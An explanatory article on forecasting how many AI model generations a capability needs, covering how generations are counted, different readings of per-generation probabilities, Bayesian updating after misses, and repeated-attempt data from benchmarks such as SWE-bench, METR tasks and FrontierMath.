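# Forecasting how many model generations a capability needs

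## What counts as a generation, and what a per-generation probability means

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release their models in series, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and forecasters tend to measure progress in these generations. A forecaster picks something the latest model cannot do, such as running a research project without help, and estimates the probability that the next model will be able to do it. Forecasters often use the same figure for the models that follow.

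Suppose the next model has a 20% chance of having a capability, and we want the chance that at least one of the next four has it. (The 20% and the other chances in the worked examples are invented.) The usual answer is 59%, because the chance that all four lack the capability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. That is correct on one reading of "20%", but two other natural readings give 80% and 20%. All three answers also assume that people agree on which models are "the next four", which is less obvious than it sounds.

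### Which models count

A generation is a new model, or family of models, that is a large step beyond the last. This step is hard to measure. A forecaster can go by the version name, a fixed multiple of compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), or a gain on a capability index.

For years, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT with around 100 times more compute than the one before, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some forecasters prefer to count effective compute, which also includes gains from better algorithms, and on that scale a GPT generation is an increase of about 500 times. The choice of measure changes how long a generation takes. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A 100-fold increase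 in raw compute then takes about 3.3 years and a 500-fold increase in effective compute about 2.5, so a forecast for the next decade covers three generations measured by raw compute and four measured by effective compute.

Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, which would break the pattern of each generation using more than the last. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text; in post-training, the developer refines it for particular uses. Most language models used to get about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training unusually effective, so that a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. OpenAI applied these methods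 to a model smaller than GPT-4.5, probably because competition left it too little time to run the experiments needed at the larger size.

This comparison covers only the final training run. If the experiments leading up to that run are included, Epoch AI expects that GPT-5 took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

An index of capability avoids the question of inputs altogether. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Each model gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

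score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%; a much stronger one should score close to 100%. Since many models share some benchmarks, the method can place two models on one scale even if nobody ever gave them the same test. The scale has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps".

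The table compares the two measures. The compute estimates and index scores come from Epoch AI, and the other figures are calculated from them, counting a 100-fold increase in compute as one full step.

| Model | Training compute (calculations) | Steps of compute beyond GPT-4 | Index score | Share of the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 125.8 | 0 |
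| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.63 | 137.6 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.25 | 150.0 | 1 |

GPT-5 is one generation after GPT-4 by name but only a quarter of a generation by compute, which puts it behind the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's compute as speculative, but the true figure would have to be about thirty times larger to make a full generation. Ho and colleagues warn that the index has limits too, since no single number captures everything a model can do. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, so a full jump on the index may not bring a full jump in the skill a forecaster cares about. When Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it accepted that no single objective measure of long-term improvement exists.

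Counting generations by version name can hide failed attempts. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at "GPT-5". Josh You, an analyst there, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged the model worse at coding than a rival from Anthropic and saw that as a disaster. If that account is right, OpenAI chose the name after seeing the result, and anyone who counts only whole-numbered GPTs leaves out a disappointing model.

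Counting every change of leader as a generation, by contrast, gives too many. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days. From February 2024 through June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI released only one whole-numbered GPT in that period. The count of 17 overstates the number of large steps because any rise in the estimated score counts as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch AI also refits the index as new data come in, which can shift old scores. The Decoder's article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the record as a move to faster but smaller jumps.

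A forecaster has to specify whether the probability is per release, per year or per fixed increase in compute. If someone estimates a 20% chance per generation while picturing a step the size of GPT-4 to GPT-5, that estimate is of little use for a new leading model that arrives seven weeks after the last one and beats it by a point.

### Three readings of the same 20%

To define the per-generation probability, we first define the arrival as the first generation that has the capability, according to a test fixed in advance. We also assume that later generations keep the capability. This is usually reasonable for a developer's main line of models, though a cheaper successor could lose it.

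"Generation 3 has a 20% chance" may mean that the capability has a 20% chance of first appearing in generation 3. This is the first-arrival chance. Because a capability can first appear only once, the chances for different generations can be added, and 20% for each of four generations gives 80% in total. A fifth generation at 20% would bring the total to 100%, leaving no chance of a first appearance in any later generation.

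The phrase may also mean that generation 3 will have the capability, whether or not an earlier one already did. This is the presence chance. If later models keep what earlier ones had, the chance that any of the four has the capability is simply the chance that the fourth has it, which is 20%. Someone who gives the same presence chance to all four is saying, perhaps without noticing, that the last three add nothing. (Drop the assumption that models keep the capability, and the answer can lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, depending on how far the successes overlap.)

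The phrase may instead mean the chance that generation 3 will have the capability given that generations 1 and 2 both lacked it. Statisticians call this conditional chance the hazard, and only this interpretation gives the familiar 59%.

| What "20% for each generation" means | Conditional chances it implies, generations 1 to 4 | Chance that at least one of the four has it |
|---|---|---|
| First-arrival chance | 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% | 80% |
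| Presence chance | 20%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% |
| Conditional chance | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 59% |

The middle column shows how much the readings' forecasts differ. Under a flat first-arrival chance, success becomes more likely after each miss because the same 20 points come out of a smaller remainder, which falls from 100 to 80, 60 and then 40.

Reliability engineers draw the same distinction for the failure of a part instead of the arrival of a capability. MathPages' *Prior and Conditional Probabilities* gives two answers to how likely a part is to fail during its nth mission, one calculated before the first mission and one calculated after the part has survived n − 1 missions. In one of its examples, parts wear out with age, a typical life is around 2,000 hours, and each mission lasts ten hours. A part that has survived 399 missions has about a one-in-three chance of failing on the 400th. Before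 the first mission, the chance that it would fail on exactly the 400th was below one in a hundred trillion, because almost no part lasts that long.

A forecaster who expects nothing soon but a great deal from the sixth or seventh generation may still give generation 7 a small chance of being the first with the capability. That chance may be small only because an earlier generation will probably already have it.

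### The chain rule

Conditional chances are the ones to multiply. Write h₁ for the conditional chance of the first generation, h₂ for that of the second, and so on. Then

P(no arrival in n generations) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

The capability is still missing after n generations only if the first lacks it, the second lacks it given that the first did, the third lacks it given that the first two did, and so on through the nth. The chance that at least one generation has it is one minus the chance that all n lack it.

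If the conditional chances for four successive generations are 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the first generation has the capability in 200 of 1,000 possible futures, which leaves 800. The second has it in 15% of those 800, which leaves 680. After the third, 612 remain, and after the fourth, about 581. At least one of the four therefore has the capability in about 419 futures, or 42%.

This calculation does not assume that the generations are independent. If they were, learning that one generation failed would not change the probability for the next, but in the example the chance drops after every miss. The product is still exact because each factor already takes the earlier misses into account. The objection people sometimes raise, that model releases are not independent, is valid when a forecaster works out h₁ and reuses it for every later generation, but it does not apply to the multiplication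 itself.

The rule also turns conditional chances into first-arrival chances. The chance that the capability first arrives in generation 3 is the chance that the first two generations missed it, multiplied by h₃. In the example, that is 0.68 × 0.10, or 6.8%. Estimates of 10% and 6.8% for generation 3 can therefore express the same forecast, the first as a conditional chance and the second as a first-arrival chance.

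### What a miss does to the forecast

The chain rule needs h₂ and gives no help in finding it. For that a forecaster has to ask what a first miss would reveal, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule. A prior is a probability held before some piece of evidence comes in; a posterior is the revised probability afterwards. The rule says how to get from one to the other:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence),

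where the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% prior to a capability being easy to reach and 50% to it being hard. Each generation has a 35% chance of having the capability if it is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard, which average to the 20% in the opening question. The first generation then comes out without it. The probability of that was 65% in the easy case and 95% in the hard one, or 80% overall. The posterior for "easy" is therefore 0.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.8, or about 41%, and the posterior for "hard" is about 59%. Weighting the 35% and 5% by these posteriors gives h₂, the probability for the second generation, of about 17%. The forecast has dropped three points because the miss is evidence that the capability is hard, even though the technology has not become worse.

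All this depends on knowing that a miss happened. The 65% and 95% figures are probabilities of a definite event, and there is no such event unless people define success before the release. Otherwise, a sceptic can ask for more from an impressive model, an enthusiast can find partial success in a weak one, and neither has to revise their estimates.

When a test gives a graded score, a forecaster can be tempted to choose the passing threshold after seeing the result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a benchmark that has AI systems rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. That score counts as having the capability if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 60%. Either threshold is defensible if the forecaster chose it before seeing the score. The forecaster should also decide beforehand which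 tools, what budget and how many tries a model gets, since a generous allowance on any of these can turn a fail into a pass.

The same bulletin describes EBR-bench, a test that is in place before the capability it measures. Models play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI had seen little evidence that they do, and it plans to keep the benchmark to detect when that changes. A forecaster estimating the per-generation chance of "learns from experience" could start with this benchmark, but would still have to specify how much improvement from the early games to the later ones counts as learning.

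## Why repeating the same probability for each release misleads

Suppose again that a forecaster gives the next release a 20% chance of having a capability and expects four releases in the period she cares about. Repeating the 20% for each gives the familiar 59% for at least one success. That is right only if a release would still have a 20% chance after all the earlier ones had failed, and the reasoning that produced the 20% often implies something else. (The percentages in the worked examples are again invented.)

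### One unknown behind four releases

Say the forecaster doesn't know whether current training methods can produce the capability at all. She thinks there is a 40% chance that they can, in which case each release has a 50% chance of succeeding. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they can't, however many releases follow. The next release's chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5, the same 20%.

Suppose the methods cannot work in 600 of 1,000 possible futures. In the other 400, the first release succeeds in 200, the second in 100 of the 200 that remain, the third in 50 and the fourth in 25. The chance of success within four releases is then 375 in 1,000, or 37.5%, which is more than 20 percentage points below the 59%.

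Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from. A first miss has a probability of 0.5 if the methods suffice and 1 if they don't, or 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 overall. After the miss, the probability that the methods suffice is 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 25%, and the second release has half of that, 12.5%. After k misses,

P(methods suffice | k misses) = 0.4 × 0.5ᵏ ÷ (0.4 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.6),

and the next release again has half of the result.

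| Misses so far | Chance that the methods suffice | Chance that the next release succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.10 ÷ 0.70 = 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 7.7% | 3.8% |

Multiplying the chances of a miss at each release, 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.929 × 0.962, gives a 0.625 chance that all four miss, which matches the count of futures. If the methods suffice, the fourth release has the same 50% chance of success as the first. The chance of a miss rises only because each miss lowers the forecaster's confidence in the methods.

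The error grows with the number of releases. Over ten releases, a constant 20% gives an overall probability of 89%, but the true probability can never exceed 40%, the chance that the methods work at all. The constant-20% forecast passes this limit at the third release, when it reaches 49%. These four releases give the same overall probability as about 2.1 independent chances of 20%, and an endless series of them would be equivalent to only 2.3.

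This reasoning applies only if the forecaster is unsure about something the releases share. If each release instead used a newly chosen method with an independent 40% chance of being adequate, she would be just as unsure about any single release, but she would learn nothing about the next release from a miss, and 59% would be right.

### Why a shared unknown always lowers the total

The same thing happens with any shared chance of success, whatever values the forecaster thinks it might take. Let p be that chance. For any given p the releases are independent, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Since she doesn't know p, her probability of n misses is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the values she considers possible, written E[(1 − p)ⁿ]. Someone who reuses the average chance, E[p], computes (1 − E[p])ⁿ instead. The claim is that

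1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves that bend upwards, and the proof is short. Between p = 0 and p = 1 the curve (1 − p)ⁿ bends upwards or is straight, because its second derivative, n(n − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², is never negative. Such a curve never falls below any of its tangent lines. Write m for E[p] and take the tangent at m:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ − n(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹(p − m).

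The average of p − m over the possible values of p is zero, so averaging both sides removes the last term and leaves E[(1 − p)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ. Subtracting each side from one reverses the inequality and gives the claim. With two or more releases, the two sides are equal only if the forecaster is certain of p.

For two releases, the error equals the variance of p, which measures how widely its possible values spread around the average. In the example, p is 0.5 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.06. Using a constant 20% gives 36% for two releases, six points above the true figure of 30%.

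The table compares four forecasters who all give the next release 20%. The second holds the easy-or-hard view used earlier to introduce Bayes' rule.

| Belief about the shared chance p | Conditional chances, releases 1 to 4 | At least one success in four |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 59% |
| 35% or 5%, equally likely | 20%, 17%, 15%, 12% | 50% |
| 50% (with probability 40%) or 0% | 20%, 12.5%, 7.1%, 3.8% | 37.5% |
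| 100% (with probability 20%) or 0% | 20%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 20% |

The 20% alone therefore determines very little about the next four releases. A forecaster also has to say how much of her doubt is about luck with a particular release and how much is about a fact common to all of them. In this model, the conditional chance never rises after a miss, because each miss shifts belief towards lower values of p.

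### Chances that already include earlier successes

A forecaster can also overstate the total by multiplying figures of the wrong kind, even if she doesn't assume independence. Suppose she expects steady progress and gives generation 1 a 20% chance of having the capability, generation 2 a 35% chance and generation 3 a 50% chance. These are presence chances, so the total for the three generations is the last figure, 50%. If she instead multiplies the chances of a miss and subtracts the result from 1, she gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.5, or 74%.

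The 74% counts the same futures several times, because the 50% for generation 3 already includes the 20% of futures in which generation 1 had the capability. Each generation's conditional chance is the increase in the cumulative probability divided by the probability that all earlier generations missed. Generation 2 adds 15 points out of the 80 in which generation 1 missed, so its conditional chance is 15 ÷ 80, or 18.75%. Generation 3 adds another 15 out of the remaining 65, or 23%. The chance of three misses is then 0.8 × 0.8125 × 0.769, or 50%, which matches the 50% forecast for generation 3.

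The mistake is easy to make with dated forecasts. "35% by the end of next year" and "50% by the end of the year after" are cumulative probabilities, so they should not be entered into the product as if they were separate chances. Ignoring these later figures and repeating the original 20% for all three generations happens to work well here. It gives 49%, close to the forecast 50%, because the conditional chance dips slightly at generation 2 and then recovers.

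### When a miss raises the next chance

Some capabilities may depend on reaching a certain scale. Suppose the forecaster is sure that enough compute will produce the capability but doesn't know how much is enough, and she thinks it is equally likely to take 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 generations. This is the flat first-arrival chance from earlier, so each generation's chance of having the capability, given that no earlier one did, rises from 20% to 25%, 33% and 50% over the first four generations. The chance that it arrives within those four is 80%. If she repeated 20% for each generation, she would get 59%, which is 21 points too low.

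People search for lost objects under the same conditions. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied a person looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, all equally likely. Write L for the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n for the number of drawers and i for the number already found empty. Then

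chance that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i) ÷ (n − iL),

chance that it is in the next drawer = L ÷ (n − iL).

Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the item is in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer. After seven empty drawers, the chance for the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, and the chance for the eighth drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

A forecaster might give an 80% chance that the capability first appears in one of the next four generations, all equally likely, and a 20% chance that it never appears. Her probability for each generation, given that the earlier ones lacked the capability, is 20%, 25%, 33% and then 50%. A second forecaster, who is sure the capability will arrive within five generations, all equally likely, gives the same four figures. If all four generations lack the capability, however, the second forecaster gives the fifth a 100% chance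 and the first gives it none. Each of the first three misses raises the first forecaster's probability for the next release but lowers her probability that the capability will ever appear, which falls from 80% to 75%, 67% and 50%, and then to zero after the fourth miss.

Most people don't reason this way. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, one about the desk and one about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running. None gave the correct set of probabilities, and only 12 got both directions right. In 81 of the 122 answers, students held some probability constant, and in 38 of those it was the chance for each drawer or each five-minute wait. The forecaster who repeats 20% makes the same mistake, though here it made people too pessimistic about the next drawer. Falk and colleagues suggest that people treat a probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour,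 when it describes what they know about the letter. The experiment tested students on paper, so it doesn't show that experienced forecasters do the same, but the arithmetic was no harder than a forecast over several releases requires.

Another version of the problem had ten drawers with two of them locked, which made the 20% chance of failure visible. A third of a new group of 54 then answered correctly. The doubter's forecast works in the same way with five drawers, one for each generation and a locked one for "never". Every miss removes an open drawer and leaves the locked one where it was. (None of the students who solved the new desk problem went on to solve the bus problem, so the trick may not carry over by itself.)

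*Never-ending Search for Innovation* describes a research problem with the same structure.

The researcher in this 2024 paper is looking for a parasite. If she is sure that she can detect it and that it lives in only one environment, failing to find it in soil makes her more confident of finding it in water. But if she doubts that she can detect it, an empty soil sample is also evidence that her equipment can't, and that makes her less confident of finding it in water.

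Both effects are present in a forecast of AI capabilities, and it helps to write the conditional chance as a product:

chance for the next release = P(methods suffice | misses so far) × P(next release succeeds | methods suffice, misses so far).

A miss cannot raise the first factor, but it may raise the second if it brings the developer closer to a threshold. In the example with a 40% chance that the methods suffice, the second factor stayed at 50% while the first fell sharply, so the product fell. In the five-drawer example, the first factor fell from 80% to 75%, 67% and 50%, but the second rose from 25% to 33%, 50% and 100%, so the product rose.

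Repeating the first probability overstates the total if a failure lowers the chance of success at the next release, and understates it if a failure raises that chance. If the chance falls and later rises, the errors partly cancel, and the forecaster has to multiply the chances of failure at each release to find out whether repeating the first figure overstates or understates the total.

Engineers who test safety-critical software have reached a similar conclusion about independence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) modelled a program whose chance of failing on one run may depend on whether it failed on the previous run, and asked how confident an assessor could be that its overall failure rate was low enough. Assuming independence sometimes made the assessor too confident and sometimes did no harm, depending on the program's true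 reliability, the order of its successes and failures, and the kind of dependence between runs. In some scenarios, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few. This can happen because, if each run tends to have the same result as the last, a thousand successes in a row may provide little more information than one.

### What generations share

Salako and Zhao list several reasons why software runs fail together. An early error may corrupt the program's internal state, difficult inputs may come in clusters, or conditions may get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into worsening weather. Model generations are separate products, so a corrupted state doesn't carry over in the same way, but they have other things in common.

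The most important factor that model generations share is the training method. If a model can't keep learning after release because of how it was trained, a larger model trained the same way probably can't either. Data can have a similar effect. Skills that people seldom write down are scarce in the text that every generation learns from, and adding more of the same text may not add many examples of them.

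If a shortage of chips holds back two or three generations in a row, a miss by the first makes misses by the others more likely. A data centre that opens in two years may help only the later generations, and then an early miss is weak evidence about them. Tests are easier to overlook because they aren't part of the model. If a benchmark marks correct answers as wrong, every generation may fail it, and the forecaster will mistake a fault in the test for evidence about the technology.

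A forecaster should therefore ask what has changed since the last miss. When developers found the 2024 reasoning methods described earlier, older models' failures became weaker evidence about newer models. If the forecaster in the 40% example had seen three misses, her confidence in the old methods would have fallen to 7.7%, but she would have no reason to apply that figure to a method that works differently.

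Counting more releases doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the same progress into more releases shouldn't change the total chance of success. At 20% each, the 17 leading models that Epoch AI counted would give a 98% chance of success, though few of them were full steps. If four minor releases together make up one full step, and the full step has a 20% chance, each minor release can have only about a 5.4% chance, even if they are independent.

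The same problem arises with rival laboratories. Suppose four of them release comparable models at about the same time, all relying on a method that has a 40% chance of working, as before. If each model then has its own 50% chance of success when the method works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37.5%. If the 50% is instead the chance that all four models, rather than none, have enough compute, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 20%, the same as for a single model.

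Trying a different method can raise the chance of success much more than repeating the same one. A fifth release that shares its method with the first four raises the chance from 37.5% to 38.75%. If the fifth release comes instead from a laboratory with an unrelated method and its own independent 20% chance, the total rises to 50%, a gain ten times as large. Real laboratories lie between these extremes, since they hire from each other and read the same research but also keep some of their methods secret. A forecaster who wants to count a rival's model as a new trial should be able to name something about it that could succeed where the others failed.

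### The opposite error in chains of required steps

A forecast over several releases comes true if any one of them succeeds. Other forecasts require every step in a chain to succeed, and for those a shared cause makes overall success more likely than it would be if the steps were independent. If four required steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%. Suppose instead that all four depend on whether investment holds up, which also has a 50% chance. Each step has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Any single step still has a 50% chance, but the chance that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or about 33%.

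This is Jensen's inequality again, with pⁿ in place of (1 − p)ⁿ. A shared cause makes the steps all succeed or all fail more often than they would if they were independent. That lowers the chance of at least one success in four attempts and raises the chance of four successes in four. Multiplying still gives the right answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. In this example, those probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%. They rise because success at the first step means investment has probably held up, which makes the later steps much more likely to succeed.

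In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a chain of ten steps to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which set the high bar of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The middle column gives their estimate for each step by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The running product is calculated from those estimates.

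| Required step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% |
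| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

Critics objected that the steps are correlated. Cheaper running costs and greater chip production, for example, seem likely to occur together, so the chance of both should exceed the product of their separate chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and they would have put it much lower without that assumption. Conditioning also lowered some of their estimates, because they thought a world on course for transformative AGI would face higher risks of war and regulation.

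That reply is a good answer to the claim that correlated steps can't be multiplied, but critics found places where the ten estimates might not be as conditional as they should be. Much of the estimated risk of war came from a possible conflict over Taiwan, where chip production is concentrated. But that estimate is conditional on chip production having already grown massively, in which case Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders accepted that the estimate might rely too heavily on where chips are made today. Another critic doubted that severe depressions would be as common as in the past if AI were already taking over a large share of work.

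Small errors of this kind compound over ten steps. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%, and a mean of 79% would raise the combined probability to 10%. It is hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and a forecaster who assumes a world too much like the present will tend to set the later estimates too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will almost inevitably produce low odds. They invited readers to substitute their own figures, but thought that reaching 10% would take unreasonably high ones.

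Other critics questioned whether every step was necessary. Better algorithms might make up for a shortage of chips, and a very capable AI might manage with existing robots. If success is possible without one of the steps, multiplying the probabilities of all the steps leaves out some of the routes to success. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had kept the steps general enough to avoid this, and asked which routes they had missed.

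One critic noted that the list has five events that could derail progress and none that could accelerate it. He added three accelerating events, each with an illustrative 5% chance, and left the ten original estimates unchanged. This raised the overall probability from 0.4% to about 14%, or to around 3% if each added event had a 1% chance. He conceded that if AGI is decades away, progress is easier to derail than to rescue, so treating the two kinds of event equally may be too generous. In reply, those defending the paper agreed that including accelerating events was reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers.

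## Repeated attempts by one model: a measured test of independence

The examples so far have assumed how much one release's failure reveals about the next. There are too few releases to measure this well. But one model can attempt the same problem thousands of times, so researchers can count how often a late attempt succeeds after all earlier ones failed.

### What 250 attempts can do

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The models had no access to their earlier attempts.

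One of their five tests was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. In each attempt, a model called DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct spent a whole working session exploring and editing a project's code, and the project's own tests checked the result. To save money, the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per problem. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

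That is a big improvement, but much less than a forecaster would have expected by giving every attempt on every problem a 15.9% chance of success. The chance that 250 such attempts all fail is 0.841²⁵⁰, less than one in a billion billion, so on that assumption the model should have solved practically every problem, and exceeded 56% by the fifth attempt. The second and last columns of the table are calculated from Brown and colleagues' results.

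| Attempts per problem | Solved if every attempt had a 15.9% chance | Actually solved | Average chance per attempt on a still-unsolved problem, since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| 250 | almost 100% | 56% | 0.2% |

Attempts at the same problem did not interfere with each other, but they shared an unknown, the problem's difficulty, just as the earlier example had a shared unknown in the adequacy of the training methods. The model solved the easy problems within a few attempts, which left the hard ones for later. Each failure is therefore evidence that the problem is hard.

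A problem also counts as solved here if just one answer among thousands is right. Software tests can pick out that answer, but many tasks have no such check. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematical word problems. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used standard methods to choose one final answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A forecaster should decide in advance whether "can do it" means producing a right answer at least once or also being able to select it.

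### From exponential curves to a power law

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance decays exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. But Brown and colleagues found that results over a whole benchmark often improve much more slowly, roughly along a power law, where cutting the failures by a given factor requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

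Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. A simple case is a benchmark whose problems have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 ÷ (k + 1).

One attempt leaves half the problems unsolved, nine leave a tenth and 99 leave a hundredth. If every problem had the average chance of 50%, seven attempts would leave less than a hundredth. The difference comes entirely from problems with p close to zero, which make up a growing share of those left. After k misses, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 ÷ (k + 2), so it falls from 50% at the first attempt to 1% after 98 misses.

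Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. (They work with the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the unsolved share once most problems have been solved.) The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = ½, more problems are nearly impossible, and halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the results implies a density of this form near p = 0.

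They checked the explanation against Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia, a family of small models, on 128 MATH problems. The curve for each problem was exponential, as the formula requires, and the average over all the problems followed a power law.

A power law still reaches 100% eventually, however slowly. If some problems have p equal to zero, the curve levels off below 100%. The two cases are hard to tell apart because N attempts can't reliably distinguish a chance of zero from one well below 1 in N. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, no Pythia model solved any problem in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The chance of success may have been zero, but a chance of one in a million would probably have produced the same result.

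### Tasks that always, sometimes or never succeed

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, rates models by time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 50% time horizon does not show whether the model has an even chance on each task of that length or reliably completes half of them and fails the rest.

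Repeated attempts by one model are partly independent. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin reported METR's internal rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% level, the model completes about a third every time, about a third some of the time and about a third never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the same split for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours.

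Suppose the middle third succeed half the time, which is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. A single attempt then succeeds on 1/3 + 1/6, or 50%, of the tasks. With ten attempts, the share that succeed at least once is

1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 67%.

Ten independent attempts at 50% would give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Most of the difference already appears by the second attempt. Two thirds of the tasks that fail the first time never succeed, so the second attempt has only a 17% chance of success. After two failures, the third attempt has a 10% chance.

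As Wiblin pointed out, more attempts help only with the middle group, and a company can't take people out of a set of tasks if the AI never completes a third of them. But METR normally runs each task six times, and an AI with a 10% chance of completing a task on each run has a 53% chance of failing all six. With enough attempts, the AI may therefore complete some of the bottom third.

### How much GPT-5 could reach in 2025

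FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI runs it, and OpenAI paid for it and has access to part of it. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch AI sorts the problems into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4.

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. The last column of the table shows how many problems GPT-5 would have solved if it had a 29% chance of solving each one in a single run, which was its average across all the problems.

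| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Expected with a constant 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 101 | 145 |
| 4 | 114 | 218 |
| 8 | 123 | 272 |
| 16 | 130 | 289 |
| 32 | 134 | 290 |

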